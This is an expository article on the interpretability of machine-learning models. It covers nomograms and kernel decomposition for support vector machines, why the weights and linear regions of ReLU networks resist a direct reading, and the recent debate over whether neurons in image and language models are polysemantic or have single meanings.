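A nomogram is a chart for working out a model's prediction by hand. The reader finds the points for each feature's value on that feature's scale, adds them up, and converts the total into a probability. In *Nomograms for visualizing support vector machines*, Jakulin, Mozina and colleagues (2005) drew nomograms for trained support vector machines, using logistic regression to turn the machine's score into a probability. The method works if the kernel splits into parts that each use only one or two features.

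Van Belle and colleagues asked how far this works with ordinary kernels. They count a machine as explainable if its score is a sum of contributions from single features and pairs of features, which they draw as coloured bars and maps. The sum is always exact for a polynomial kernel of degree two or less, or when there are only two features. In other cases, they expand the kernel into a series, keep the terms with one or two features and put the rest into a remainder, which must be small for the chart to be valid.

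One of their tests uses points on two concentric circles, with a third, irrelevant feature. They trained two machines with Gaussian kernels, and both classified every training and test point correctly. In the first machine γ was 2, so only very close points counted as similar. Its chart matched the machine's answer on only 41 per cent of the training points, which is worse than tossing a coin. The remainder had a correlation of −0.993 with the term for the two relevant features, so large parts of the expansion were cancelling each other out. In the second machine γ was 1/128, the remainder was negligible, and the chart matched the machine's answer every time.

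Accuracy was therefore no reason to prefer either machine, but only one had a readable chart. Van Belle and colleagues suggest choosing a lower degree or a smaller γ when several settings perform equally well. This isn't always possible. When the two classes wound around each other in a spiral, the machine predicted well only with a large γ, and no setting gave both good predictions and a small remainder. On a checkerboard pattern, the chart agreed with a Gaussian machine on 56 per cent of the training points and with a degree-four polynomial machine on 99 per cent. The polynomial machine was also more accurate on new points, at 96 per cent against 91.

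Real data can be much easier. For a support vector machine with a Gaussian kernel that predicted diabetes in women of Pima heritage from seven features, the chart gave the same answer as the machine in every case. The pairs of features hardly mattered. A doctor could use the chart instead of the machine and get the same accuracy, 78 per cent.

### Splitting the function instead of the decision

Soto-Larrosa and colleagues sort their 46,656 coefficients into groups and measure the size of each group, rather than reducing them to a shorter formula. Their kernels use orthogonal polynomials, scaled so that the squared coefficients add up to the squared norm of the function, which training keeps small to get a wide margin. Each group of terms, such as those with exactly two features, therefore has a definite share of the squared norm.

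They tested the method on four artificial problems and arranged the test data so that all four machines were exactly 90 per cent accurate. In one machine, terms with a single feature made up 99.6 per cent of the squared norm. In another, which had learned the product rule, pairs made up 99.8 per cent. Pairs still accounted for 19 per cent when the rule was purely linear, because the shares describe the trained machine and not the rule behind the data.

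Their medical example has 310 patients and six measurements of the pelvis and lower spine. The machine they selected has 729 coefficients and classifies 83.5 per cent of the test patients correctly. Single features account for 6 per cent of its squared norm, pairs for 13 per cent, and combinations of three or more for 80 per cent. A nomogram limited to single features and pairs would leave out those larger combinations.

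These shares cannot explain a decision about one patient, as the linear loan machine shows. Its weights are 0.8 for income and −0.4 for debt, with squares of 0.64 and 0.16, so income has 80 per cent of the squared norm and debt has 20 per cent. But for someone who earns 10,000 euros and owes 60,000, income contributes +0.8 to the score and debt contributes −2.4. Debt determines the outcome here despite its much smaller share. The shares also have no sign, so a reader can't tell whether a feature raises or lowers the score. To explain one patient's diagnosis in the medical example, someone would have to calculate hundreds of individual terms for that patient.

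### Can the feature weights be recovered exactly?

Groenen and Greenacre (2025) show in *Interpretable Kernels* that ordinary feature weights can exactly reproduce a kernel model's fitted values when there are at least as many features as training cases and no case's features are a weighted sum of the others'. This result holds for any kernel, including the Gaussian. With fewer features than cases, the match is approximate.

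The algebra is correct, but it would work for any set of scores. Suppose borrowers A and B from the first table had scores of 7 and 2. A weight of 2 on income and −1 on debt reproduces both exactly, since 2 × 4 − 1 = 7 and 2 × 2 − 2 = 2. Two weights can match any two scores for these borrowers. With more features than borrowers, infinitely many sets of weights would match, and the paper's formula picks the one with the smallest sum of squares. An exact match on the training cases is therefore no evidence that the kernel model uses the features according to those weights.

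The two models give different scores to new cases. For an applicant with twice A's income and twice A's debt, the linear weights give a score of 14. A Gaussian model fitted to the same two scores, with γ = 1 and no constant, gives almost zero because the applicant isn't similar to either borrower. Groenen and Greenacre note that a kernel model's prediction for a new case is not a linear combination of its features, and that using the linear weights on new cases has a drawback even when the match on the training data is perfect.

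Their experiments show how large the cost can be. In the first one, they predicted the sugar content of apples from 255 features based on light measurements, with 119 apples for training. The two versions had identical errors on the training apples, but the kernel version did better on new ones more often than the linear version. The second experiment used 48 groups of gut bacteria to predict Crohn's disease in 975 samples, so the match was only approximate. These are the median error rates over 100 random splits of the data:

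| Model | Training error | Test error |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian kernel | 2.9% | 16.3% |
| Linear version of the kernel model | 17.3% | 20.0% |
| Ordinary logistic regression | 16.9% | 20.6% |

The kernel model was the most accurate on the test data in all 100 splits. The linear version performed much like ordinary logistic regression. Its weights were a shrunken version of the logistic weights and varied less from split to split. A hospital could reasonably use the linear version as a readable model. But its weights don't explain the kernel model's decisions, since the linear version loses most of the accuracy that the kernel added.

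### Are these machines transparent or opaque?

Much of the literature treats all support vector machines as hard to interpret. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues classed the whole family as opaque at all three levels. Pal lists model interpretation among its shortcomings. Vilone and Longo (2020), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, cite reviews on extracting readable rules from these machines, a task that makes sense only if the machines are hard to read as they are. By contrast, Jakulin and colleagues wrote that nomograms can clearly expose the internal structure of a technique that people had thought of as a black box, and Christmann and Hable recommend additive machines when a company has to explain its predictions to clients.

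Specifying the kernel resolves most of this disagreement. A linear kernel gives one weight per feature, and a sum of one-feature kernels gives one curve per feature, so both machines are decomposable if the features have clear meanings. A polynomial kernel of degree two adds squares and products of features, which people can follow when there are only a few. A machine with a Gaussian kernel over all the features is usually not decomposable. Its score may still be close to a sum of small terms, as in the diabetes example, but someone has to check this for each trained machine. The machine is also not simulatable when each prediction needs thousands of kernel values.

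Algorithmic transparency, by contrast, survives all of these changes. For a given kernel and settings, training is a convex problem, so any locally best solution is still the best overall. Pal contrasts this with neural networks, whose training problem is not convex. Christmann and Hable give conditions under which exactly one function solves the problem, and the Gaussian kernel meets them. In the currency example, we could confirm the best solution by checking four scores. Because of this transparency, we can also use Steinwart's result to predict roughly how many support vectors a machine will have before training it. The survey's cross for algorithmic transparency is therefore a mistake by Lipton's definition. By the survey's own wider definition, the cross is fair for a Gaussian machine but not for a linear one.

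The guarantee covers only the training. Developers usually choose the kernel's settings by trying many combinations and keeping the one that predicts best on held-out data. Van Belle and colleagues searched a grid of 100 combinations for their Gaussian machines, and Soto-Larrosa and colleagues compared 5,070 for the spine data. This search is not a convex problem, and its outcome can determine whether the resulting machine is readable. In the two-circles test, the best-scoring setting gave the unreadable machine, although a readable one was just as accurate on new points.

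## Why can the weights of a deep network not be read like regression coefficients?

Unlike a kernel machine's formula, a neural network's formula has many weights for each of an applicant's features. If the first layer has 32 units, income has 32 weights, and so does debt. None of these weights gives the effect of income or debt on the score, and neither does the sum of a feature's weights.

Each hidden unit applies a non-linear function to the total of its weighted inputs and a constant. A common choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which keeps positive totals and turns negative ones into zero:

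relu(z) = max(0, z)

A unit is on if its total is positive and off otherwise. The first layer of units takes the features as input, each later layer takes the previous layer's outputs, and the score is a weighted sum of the last layer's outputs.

Without the ReLU, the layers would reduce to one, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is still a weighted sum. Multiplying out the formula would then give a single weight for each feature, as in the bank's loan score.

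### A network with two hidden units

Two hidden units are enough for the currency rule that the kernel machine learned:

f = 1 − relu(x₁ + x₂) − relu(−x₁ − x₂)

As before, x₁ is the currency of the loan and x₂ the currency of the salary, with +1 for euros and −1 for francs. A positive score means the loan is risky.

| Loan x₁ | Salary x₂ | First unit | Second unit | f |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
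| −1 | +1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| +1 | +1 | 2 | 0 | −1 |
| −1 | −1 | 0 | 2 | −1 |

The loan currency enters the first unit with a weight of +1 and the second with a weight of −1, and each unit enters the score with a weight of −1. Multiplying the weights along each route gives −1 and +1, which add up to zero. Switching the loan currency changes the decision for every borrower, but someone who read this sum like a regression coefficient would conclude that the currency makes no difference.

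No single number can describe the effect of x₁, because the effect depends on the sign of x₁ + x₂. If the sum is above zero, only the first unit is on and the formula becomes 1 − x₁ − x₂, so a small increase in x₁ lowers the score. If the sum is below zero, only the second unit is on and the formula becomes 1 + x₁ + x₂, so the same increase raises the score.

### Weights that depend on later layers

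A regression weight multiplies a feature and the result goes straight into the score. In a network, the result first goes through every later layer. Suppose the bank extends the currency network with a second hidden layer that has one unit:

g = 0.5 − relu(f)

Borrowers with mismatched currencies now score −0.5 and the others score 0.5. The first-layer weights haven't changed, but a positive score now means the loan is safe. For borrowers whose currencies match, the new unit is also off, so their score isn't affected by a small change to any weight before that unit.

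Larger networks have many more routes. A network with two features, three hidden layers of 32 units each and one output has 2,241 parameters. Each feature has 32 × 32 × 32 = 32,768 routes to the output, and each first-layer weight lies on 1,024 of them. For a given applicant, a route contributes the product of its four weights if all three units on it are on, and nothing otherwise. Working out what a first-layer weight does for this applicant therefore requires the weights of all the later layers and a list of the units that are on.

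### Exact formulas that hold only nearby

Once we know which units are on, the network becomes an ordinary linear formula, because each ReLU either passes its total on unchanged or outputs zero. Wei, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *AffineLens*, write the weights of this formula as a product of tables. With three hidden layers it is

local weights = W₄ D₃ W₃ D₂ W₂ D₁ W₁

where each W holds the weights of one layer and each D has a 1 for every unit that is on and a 0 for every unit that is off. A computer can work this out quickly, so every applicant can have an exact list of feature weights that looks just like a regression table.

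The list is valid only while the same units stay on. A linear region is a set of neighbouring inputs that share one linear formula. The currency network has two, one on each side of the line x₁ + x₂ = 0. If its features could take any value, an applicant with x₁ = 0.5 and x₂ = 0.1 would score 0.4 and have the local formula 1 − x₁ − x₂. By that formula, lowering x₁ by one unit should raise the score to 1.4, but the network can't produce a score above 1. The actual score is 0.6, because the change crosses the line into the other region.

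How far someone can trust local weights therefore depends partly on how many regions there are. Montúfar, Pascanu and colleagues (2014), in *On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks*, studied the largest possible number. A network with N hidden units has at most 2ᴺ regions, since each unit is either on or off. They also proved that, with two features and L layers of n units, some choice of weights gives at least

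⌊n/2⌋^(2(L−1)) × (1 + n + n(n − 1)/2)

regions, where ⌊n/2⌋ is half of n, rounded down. For three layers of 32 units, this is 256 × 256 × 529, or about 35 million. A single layer with the same 96 units can have no more than 4,657.

Depth makes such a difference because a layer can fold the space of inputs. The two units of the currency network together compute |x₁ + x₂|, which folds the plane along the line x₁ + x₂ = 0 and lays one half on top of the other. If a unit in the next layer switches on where |x₁ + x₂| passes 1, its boundary in the original plane is two lines, x₁ + x₂ = 1 and x₁ + x₂ = −1. Each further fold can multiply the number of lines.

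Montúfar and colleagues chose their weights to produce as many folds as possible. Networks with ordinary weights have far fewer regions. In *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* (2019), Hanin and Rolnick estimated that a network with N units and d features starts training with about Nᵈ/d! regions on average, regardless of how the units are divided into layers. For 96 units and two features, this gives 4,608. They trained networks on images of handwritten digits and on random points with random labels, which a network can only memorise. The number of regions never rose above a small multiple of its starting value, even when more regions would have helped. The estimate depends on assumptions about the weights that nobody has proved hold throughout training, so the evidence for trained networks comes from these experiments.

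Qi, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Expressivity Saturation*, counted the exact number of regions in networks with three layers of 32 units. They included only regions inside a square around the origin, which helps to explain why their networks started with about 1,150 regions and not 4,608. With 500 randomly labelled points, the average rose as high as 4,341 during training. With 10,000 points it fell as low as 41, but those networks had failed to learn the labels. These counts agree with the earlier finding that training doesn't produce anywhere near 35 million regions, but they show that the number can fall steeply.

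These low counts are for two features, and the number of regions grows quickly with more. Wei and colleagues trained networks with a single hidden layer and counted the regions in which every feature lies between −1 and 1:

| Hidden units | 2 features | 3 features | 4 features | 5 features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 43 | 318 | 852 | 2,684 |
| 32 | 218 | 1,864 | 10,663 | 62,027 |
| 64 | 742 | 15,800 | 188,312 | 2,149,855 |

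The last network has only about 500 parameters, so a list of its local formulas would be thousands of times longer than the network. Hanin and Rolnick's estimate gives about 18 trillion regions for a network with 96 units and ten features. Exact counts are available only for small networks, partly because counting regions is intractable in general. Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman proved in *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks* (2025) that this is true even with one hidden layer.

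The number of regions can exaggerate the problem, because neighbouring regions often have similar formulas. Crossing a boundary usually switches one unit on or off, and if that unit has little influence on the score, the local weights barely change. A refused applicant who asks about a single feature also needs only the regions along one straight line. Qi and colleagues proved that a line can cross at most 33 × 33 × 33 = 35,937 regions in a network with three layers of 32 units. When Hanin and Rolnick trained such a network on the digit images, lines crossed about 96 regions, one for each hidden unit. A program can therefore answer the applicant's question exactly, but the answer may be a list of dozens of slopes instead of one weight.

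### Different weights, same function

Even if a person knew which units were on, the size of a weight inside the network would mean little. The currency network can also be written as

f = 1 − 0.1 × relu(10x₁ + 10x₂) − relu(−x₁ − x₂)

The weights into the first unit are now ten times larger and its output weight is ten times smaller. Since relu(10z) equals 10 × relu(z), every borrower gets the same score as before. Anyone who ranked the weights by size would think the first unit mattered much more than the second.

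Swapping the two units, along with their weights, doesn't change the function either. Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025) survey such changes in *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*. *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026) counts one free scaling factor for each hidden unit and d! orderings for a layer of d units. Three hidden layers of 32 units therefore have 96 free factors and about 10¹⁰⁶ orderings. Rescaling works with functions like the ReLU but not with smooth S-shaped functions such as the hyperbolic tangent. With the hyperbolic tangent, one can instead flip the signs of a unit's input and output weights, as Zhao and colleagues note.

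Regression weights also change with the scale of a feature. If the bank measures debt in euros instead of thousands of euros, the weight of −0.10 becomes −0.0001. But the units are known, so both weights have the same meaning. A hidden unit's total has no unit of measurement, and nothing in the data determines whether it should be 2 or 20.

This obstacle is easier to remove than the other two. A developer can rescale each unit so that the squares of its incoming weights add up to 1, and list the units in a fixed order. The product along a route doesn't depend on the scale. In both versions of the currency network, for example, the route from x₁ through the first unit has a product of −1. Grillo and Montúfar (2026), in *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters*, proved that nearly every layout of a ReLU network has a range of weight settings where swapping and rescaling units are the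 only ways to change the weights without changing the function. They also found settings where other changes preserve the function, even though no unit could be removed from the network. A standardised list of weights is therefore often unique, but a reader still has to work through all the layers and regions to interpret it.

### Training without a single lowest point

Symmetry also affects training. On the convex error surface of a linear model or a support vector machine, the midpoint between two best solutions is always a best solution too. In the currency network, swapping the two units gives a second perfect solution, but halfway between the two solutions, both units have weights of zero, the score is 1 for every borrower, and half of the decisions are wrong. The network's error surface therefore has at least two low points with higher error between them.

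Several equally good low points would be harmless, but training can also get stuck at a bad one. Suppose both hidden units start with a constant of −3. The totals are then −1 or less for all four kinds of borrower, so both units are off and everyone gets the same score. Small changes to the hidden weights do not change the error. Standard training moves the weights in the direction that reduces the error, and here no direction does, although a perfect solution exists.

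Because of such dead ends, training a deep network is generally not guaranteed to reach the best solution, so deep networks lack algorithmic transparency in Lipton's sense. The outcome can also depend on the random starting weights and the order of the training data. Søgaard (2024) points out in *On the Opacity of Deep Neural Networks* that when two networks start with the same weights and are trained on the same cases in a different order, different cases can be responsible for their predictions.

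Training does not make the finished weights harder to read. Søgaard observes that a random draw could, with very low probability, produce exactly the weights that another network reached by training. The two networks would be equally easy or hard to understand, although only one had been trained.

### Which properties make a network opaque?

Søgaard uses this separation to ask where the opacity of neural networks comes from. He calls a network inference-opaque if experts who inspect it cannot say why, in general, it gives a certain output for a certain input. It is training-opaque if they cannot say how its parameters resulted from the training data. He then takes five properties that people have blamed for opacity and adds each one to a model that is easy to understand, to see whether the model becomes opaque. His starting models are a small decision tree and naive Bayes, a classifier that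 combines a separate probability for each feature.

| Property | Enough for inference-opacity? | Enough for training-opacity? |
|---|---|---|
| Size: a very large number of parameters | Yes | No |
| Continuity: values on a continuous scale | No | No |
| Nonlinearity | No | No |
| Instrumentality: parameters with no defined meaning | No | No |
| Incrementality: training on small batches in some order | No | Yes, unless the order cannot affect the result |

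To illustrate the effect of size, he imagines a naive Bayes classifier that judges film reviews. A person can follow how eight positive words outweigh four negative ones in a short review, but a very long review has more relevant words than anyone can keep in mind. Each probability would still be easy to calculate from the training data, so the classifier would not be training-opaque.

Continuity and nonlinearity do not by themselves make a model opaque, because a small tree can use thresholds for height and age and still be clear. Many tax systems also have thresholds much like a ReLU. On instrumentality, Søgaard compares hidden units to mass in physics, which is the product of volume and density. People use such combined quantities all the time. On incrementality, he argues that even a two-parameter network is training-opaque if thousands of cases have changed its parameters in an order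 nobody recorded. He reports finding no small model in the literature that is inference-opaque, and suggests that there may be none.

The currency network supports this suggestion. It is nonlinear and continuous, and nobody gave its hidden units a meaning in advance. Yet its formula simplifies to f = 1 − |x₁ + x₂|, so the score is positive only when the two features nearly cancel out, with a sum between −1 and 1. We can also use the formula to find where the network would disagree with the kernel machine's rule, −x₁x₂. For features of 3 and −1, the kernel machine would give a score of 3 and the network −1.

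The formula is so short because the two units are exact mirror images. Weights from actual training are rarely that tidy, and might look more like this:

f = 1 − relu(1.1x₁ + 0.8x₂ + 0.1) − relu(−0.9x₁ − 1.2x₂ + 0.2)

This network also classifies all four kinds of borrower correctly, but it has four linear regions:

| Units that are on | Local formula |
|---|---|
| Neither | 1 |
| First only | 0.9 − 1.1x₁ − 0.8x₂ |
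| Second only | 0.8 + 0.9x₁ + 1.2x₂ |
| Both | 0.7 − 0.2x₁ + 0.4x₂ |

A patient reader can still follow it, much as they would follow a tree with four end points. But it can no longer be summarized briefly, and x₁ now has four different weights. Søgaard's definition is about experts, so the experiment by Slack and colleagues doesn't refute it, but their result with a three-unit network suggests that networks become hard to follow at a much smaller size than linear models.

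The number of parameters alone can't explain that difference. A network with three input features, two layers of 1,000 units and no ReLUs has more than a million parameters, but multiplying them out gives just three weights and a constant. With ReLUs, a large network can't in general be reduced to a small formula this way, though nonlinearity alone isn't enough to make a model opaque. Søgaard accepts that interactions between parameters add to a network's complexity, and that one design may need a million parameters where another needs a thousand, but he still attributes the resulting opacity to size.

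His definition of inference-opacity also doesn't distinguish models that are too large to grasp from models whose weights have no separate meanings, so it counts the bank's 5,000-term score as opaque even though its weights are still meaningful. The philosopher John Zerilli, whom Søgaard discusses, makes a similar distinction between models that a person can grasp as a whole and models that a person can only inspect part by part. Zerilli links the second kind to linearity, but Søgaard replies that a simple nonlinear tree is easy to inspect. This shows that a model doesn't have to be linear for people to inspect its parts, but not that a large network is as easy to inspect as a large linear model. In Lipton's terms, both are too large to be simulatable, and the network's weights also lack the separate meanings that decomposability requires. Whether its hidden units have meanings is a different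 question.

### Attention and the size of language models

Language models typically combine layers like these with a step called attention, which determines how much the processing of one word draws on each of the others. Attention uses two tables of weights to compute two lists of numbers for every word, a query and a key. The inner product of one word's query and another's key determines how strongly the first word draws on the second.

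Only the combination of the query and key tables affects the result. If each list had one number, a query weight of 2 and a key weight of 3 would have the same effect as weights of 1 and 6. With longer lists, Zhao and colleagues show that multiplying the query table by any invertible matrix has no effect if the key table compensates for it. For lists of 64 numbers, that matrix has 4,096 entries, almost all of which can be chosen freely. A single query weight is therefore even less informative than a single weight in a ReLU layer. Attention also uses an exponential function, which is curved everywhere, so the network no longer follows an exact linear formula in the region around an input. The local weights become an approximation that gets worse with distance from the input.

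Søgaard wrote in 2024 that large language models had tens or hundreds of billions of parameters. Reading 100 billion parameters at ten seconds each would take more than 30,000 years. Developers can sometimes remove 19 of every 20 parameters with only a small drop in performance, but Søgaard notes that this still leaves 50,000 of every million.

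## Do the hidden units of a deep network have readable meanings?

In the two-unit currency network, the first hidden unit means "both currencies are euros", the second means "both are francs", and either one lowers the score. With these labels, the network is decomposable in Lipton's sense. A large network would also be decomposable if its hidden units had clear meanings. For several years much of the field believed they did not, but researchers have been debating this again since October 2026.

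### Units that respond to unrelated things

To find out what a hidden unit (or neuron) does, researchers usually run many inputs through the network and collect the ones that give the unit its highest outputs. If these are all pictures of dogs, they call the unit a dog unit. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes units of InceptionV1, an image-recognition network. Some had obvious labels, but one responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers call such a unit polysemantic, because it appears to have several unrelated meanings. Language models also have polysemantic units. In one small model, a single unit responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

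Suppose a unit in the bank's network activates both for applicants who have just moved house and for applicants who own a farm, and lowers their score by 0.3 points. The bank can report that an applicant lost 0.3 points for "having just moved or owning a farm", but this is hardly a reason. If thousands of units are like this, a list of their labels would be correct but useless as an explanation.

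### More concepts than units

The superposition hypothesis is the best-known explanation of polysemantic units. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* (2023) explains that a network with 1,000 units could represent at most 1,000 concepts if each unit stood for one, and a useful network needs far more. According to the hypothesis, each concept instead corresponds to a direction, meaning a pattern of outputs across several units, and these directions overlap, so a network can represent more concepts than it has units.

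Elhage and colleagues tested when this would pay off in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022). Each input x of their small networks stands for a concept. It is zero with a probability called the sparsity, and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The network has to squeeze all the inputs into a smaller number of hidden units h and then reconstruct them:

h = Wx

x′ = relu(Wᵀh + b)

Each column of the table W gives the direction of one concept. Wᵀ is the same table with rows and columns swapped, and b is a list of constants. Training reduces the squared difference between x and x′, with more weight on the more important concepts.

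The smallest interesting case has two concepts and one hidden unit. The network can store the first concept as a positive value and the second as a negative one:

h = x₁ − x₂, x₁′ = relu(h), x₂′ = relu(−h)

The network reconstructs either concept perfectly when it is present alone, but when both are present at full strength, they cancel out, h is zero, and the network loses both.

To see when sharing is worthwhile, suppose each concept is either present (1) or absent (0), and is present with probability p, independently of the other. Sharing the unit gives a squared error of 2 whenever both are present, so the average is 2p². Reserving the unit for the first concept and always guessing p for the second gives an average squared error of p(1 − p).

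| p | Error with a shared unit | Error with a reserved unit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0.33 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.09 |
| 0.01 | 0.0002 | 0.0099 |

Sharing is better when each concept is present less than a third of the time, and far better when concepts are rare. Elhage and colleagues found the same pattern when they trained networks with five concepts and two hidden units. When every concept was always present, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each concept was absent 80 per cent of the time, it stored four, in two opposite pairs like the one above. When each was absent 90 per cent of the time, it stored all five, with directions arranged in a pentagon.

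### Five topics in two units

Suppose a bank's network has to record which of five topics a customer's letter mentions, and has two hidden units for the purpose. A pentagon gives each topic these values:

| Topic | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Job loss | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Divorce | 0.31 | 0.95 |
| Fraud | −0.81 | 0.59 |
| Inheritance | −0.81 | −0.59 |
| New baby | 0.31 | −0.95 |

Later layers can recover a topic by taking the inner product of the hidden values with that topic's row and computing

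relu(1.45 × inner product − 0.45)

For a letter only about job loss, the inner product is 1 for job loss, 0.31 each for divorce and new baby, and −0.81 each for the other two topics. The formula turns these into 1 for job loss and 0 for the other four topics. It also works for a letter about any other single topic.

A customer might write that he has lost his job and that someone has used his card. The rows for job loss and fraud add up to (0.19, 0.59). The inner product of this sum with either row is about 0.19, so the formula gives zero for both topics. With the row for divorce it is 0.62, which gives 0.45. The network therefore misses both topics in the letter and outputs a divorce that the customer never mentioned. Such errors are called interference, and training leaves them in place if letters like this are rare enough.

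The first unit responds to all five topics and the second to four, but anyone who knows the five directions can still read the topics easily. Rotating the pentagon can't give each topic its own unit, because there are five topics and only two units. Larger networks have much more room for overlapping directions. With 1,000 units, the inner product of two random directions of length 1 typically has a magnitude of about 0.03, so a network could store many more concepts than it has units with little interference, provided that only a few are present at once.

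### Mixed units without superposition

The toy model shows that superposition can be a good solution, but a polysemantic unit doesn't prove that a network uses it. Suppose there are two topics and two units. Job loss gives both units a value of 1, while divorce gives the first unit 1 and the second −1. The first unit fires for both topics. Yet there are as many units as topics, and the topics don't interfere with each other. Half the sum of the two outputs recovers job loss exactly, and half the difference recovers divorce, even if a letter mentions both.

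A unit can also look mixed because the observer has missed what the inputs it responds to have in common. This cannot happen in the basic toy model, where concepts are independent by design, but concepts in real images and texts overlap in many ways.

Researchers who accepted superposition began looking for meanings in directions instead of single units. Their main tool was the sparse autoencoder, a second network trained on the outputs of the first one's units. It learns a long list of directions and reproduces each set of outputs as a sum of just a few of them. On the bank's letters, it should ideally find the five topics. But its reproduction is approximate, and it is a separate model trained afterwards, so any explanation based on it is post hoc. Researchers also cannot tell from the usual summary scores whether its directions reflect anything the network has learned, because autoencoders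 score well even on networks with random weights.

### The cat-and-car unit reconsidered

On 15 October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had misread the evidence. He works at Goodfire, a company that studies the insides of AI models, and had helped to find the original examples. He thinks the cat-and-car unit detects V shapes. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* reports that the unit also reacts to fox faces and V-shaped flames, and that rounded shapes push its output the other way. The Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that it fires for pool tables too, but not for a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. These results are good evidence for the new label, because "cats and cars" gives no reason to expect a response to pool tables, and a label loose enough to cover everything would not exclude the snail's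 shell.

The 2020 work also described a circuit (a group of connected units) in which a car detector seemed to spread into several dog units. Cammarata and Olah took this to mean that the network was storing information about cars in the dog units for later units to recover, as in the toy model. Cammarata now points out that no later unit recovers it, and he knows of no other published circuit of this kind.

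He also retrained InceptionV1 at the same size and on the same data, but with newer design features that help deep layers learn. Almost no units in the original's last layer were easy to interpret, but he judges 99 to 100 per cent of those in the retrained version's last layer to be easily interpretable. He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. If networks combined unrelated concepts in one unit when they ran short of units, the smallest versions should have done so most. Instead, their units covered broader concepts, such as one unit for many kinds of car where a larger network had several units. This is stronger evidence than the V shapes because it concerns whole layers and tests something the two accounts disagree about. However, it covers only image networks, and "easily interpretable" is his own assessment.

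As an alternative to superposition, Cammarata proposes recursive generalisation, in which a unit that detects one pattern comes to detect related ones during training. A unit in a language model that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and later "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished unit might call it polysemantic, but each step is easy to follow. Another example, quoted by thezvi in *I Can See Everything*, is a unit that fired mostly for "pr" but also for scrambled web addresses and some Bengali. When Cammarata decoded the addresses, he found words with "pr".

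### What counts as one main job

Cammarata's main figures for language models come from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba. Units in such models can have positive or negative outputs, and he counts each sign separately, as a "pole". He estimates that roughly 90 per cent of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots, and another 7 per cent have two related jobs. Between 2 and 4 per cent are not yet understood.

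These shares depend on how the auditor counts meanings. One unit fires strongly for the Titanic and weakly for other voyages, steam engines and other technology of the period. Cammarata treats the weak responses as offshoots rather than separate meanings, but someone who gave them equal weight could list three meanings. The shares also depend on how weak a response must be for the auditor to ignore it, and on whether the auditor counts, for example, similar idioms in two languages as one thing or two. When he examined small samples of units more closely and counted only strong responses, about 97 per cent were not arbitrary mixtures. He regards any single score as a rough guide and thinks it matters more why things share a unit.

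The Hindustan Times reports that Cammarata now puts the share of units with one main meaning at about 70 per cent, from a random sample of 500. Older figures were much lower. As he recalls, researchers at Anthropic scored the units of a small one-layer model in 2023 on a scale of 0 to 14, and the median unit got 0. In the same year, his own project at OpenAI examined GPT-2 XL, a language model with 307,200 units, and found only 1.7 per cent of them, about 5,200, interpretable by its most generous measure.

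The sample is large enough, with a margin of error of about four percentage points, but thezvi is right to object to comparing the 1.7 per cent with the 90 per cent for Qwen3-32B, since both the criterion and the model have changed. In 2023, one language model wrote a short description of each unit, and the score measured how well another model could predict the unit's outputs from that description. A unit can have one main meaning and still fail this test because the description is poor or because the unit's weak outputs are erratic. Better tools may well account for part of the rise.

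### Can the descriptions predict anything?

A description is more convincing if it predicts what a unit will do. Cammarata's colleagues tested descriptions this way in a technical companion paper. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model that uses only some of its units for each token (a word or piece of a word). They grouped each unit's responses into "modes" according to which earlier parts of the network drive the unit and which later parts use its output. Most units had a single mode or one that mattered far more than the others. For instance, one unit for Colorado also had a rare mode for tornadoes.

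They then used AI agents to experiment on the units and write descriptions of them, and tested the descriptions in three ways:

- A judge model used the description to tell whether a passage would make the unit fire. It was right 95 per cent of the time when the alternative was random text.
- The researchers switched the unit off, which made the network's predictions worse, and then replaced its strong outputs with ones simulated from the description. This undid 73 per cent of the damage that a replacement could have undone.
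- They wrote new text from the description, and it made units fire more strongly than anything in a collection of ten billion tokens.

The simulation is the most demanding of the three, because the network has to run on the outputs that the description predicts. Telling a passage about the Titanic from random text is much easier than telling it from a passage about another ship. Tigges and colleagues also found that most of a unit's influence comes from its strongest outputs, roughly the top and bottom 3 per cent, and the descriptions fit these best. They accept that some units are polysemantic.

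A unit that responds to unrelated inputs can still have a consistent effect on the output. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) describe a unit in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, that fires for a question about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for one about the author of the Bible's fourth Gospel. In both cases it makes the word "John" more likely. Shone and Dunlap found that units add two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled. This figure isn't comparable with Cammarata's shares, which count units rather than single cases, but it suggests that lists of inputs made units look more mixed than they are.

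### Objections to the new figures

Some OpenAI employees welcomed the essay as a historic breakthrough, but specialists were less enthusiastic. IBTimes UK reports that Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, called it interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". He thinks Cammarata's definition of a unit with a single meaning is too loose, and several of the essay's examples still look polysemantic to him.

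Part of this disagreement is about words. Nanda and Cammarata could agree on every input that makes the Titanic unit fire and still disagree on whether it has one meaning. Someone who wants an explanation has more reason to care whether the label would lead them to expect the unit to fire on steam engines. "Titanic" alone would not, but "ships and technology of the Titanic's time" might. A longer label can always cover more of what a unit does, but an explanation with thousands of long labels is harder to use.

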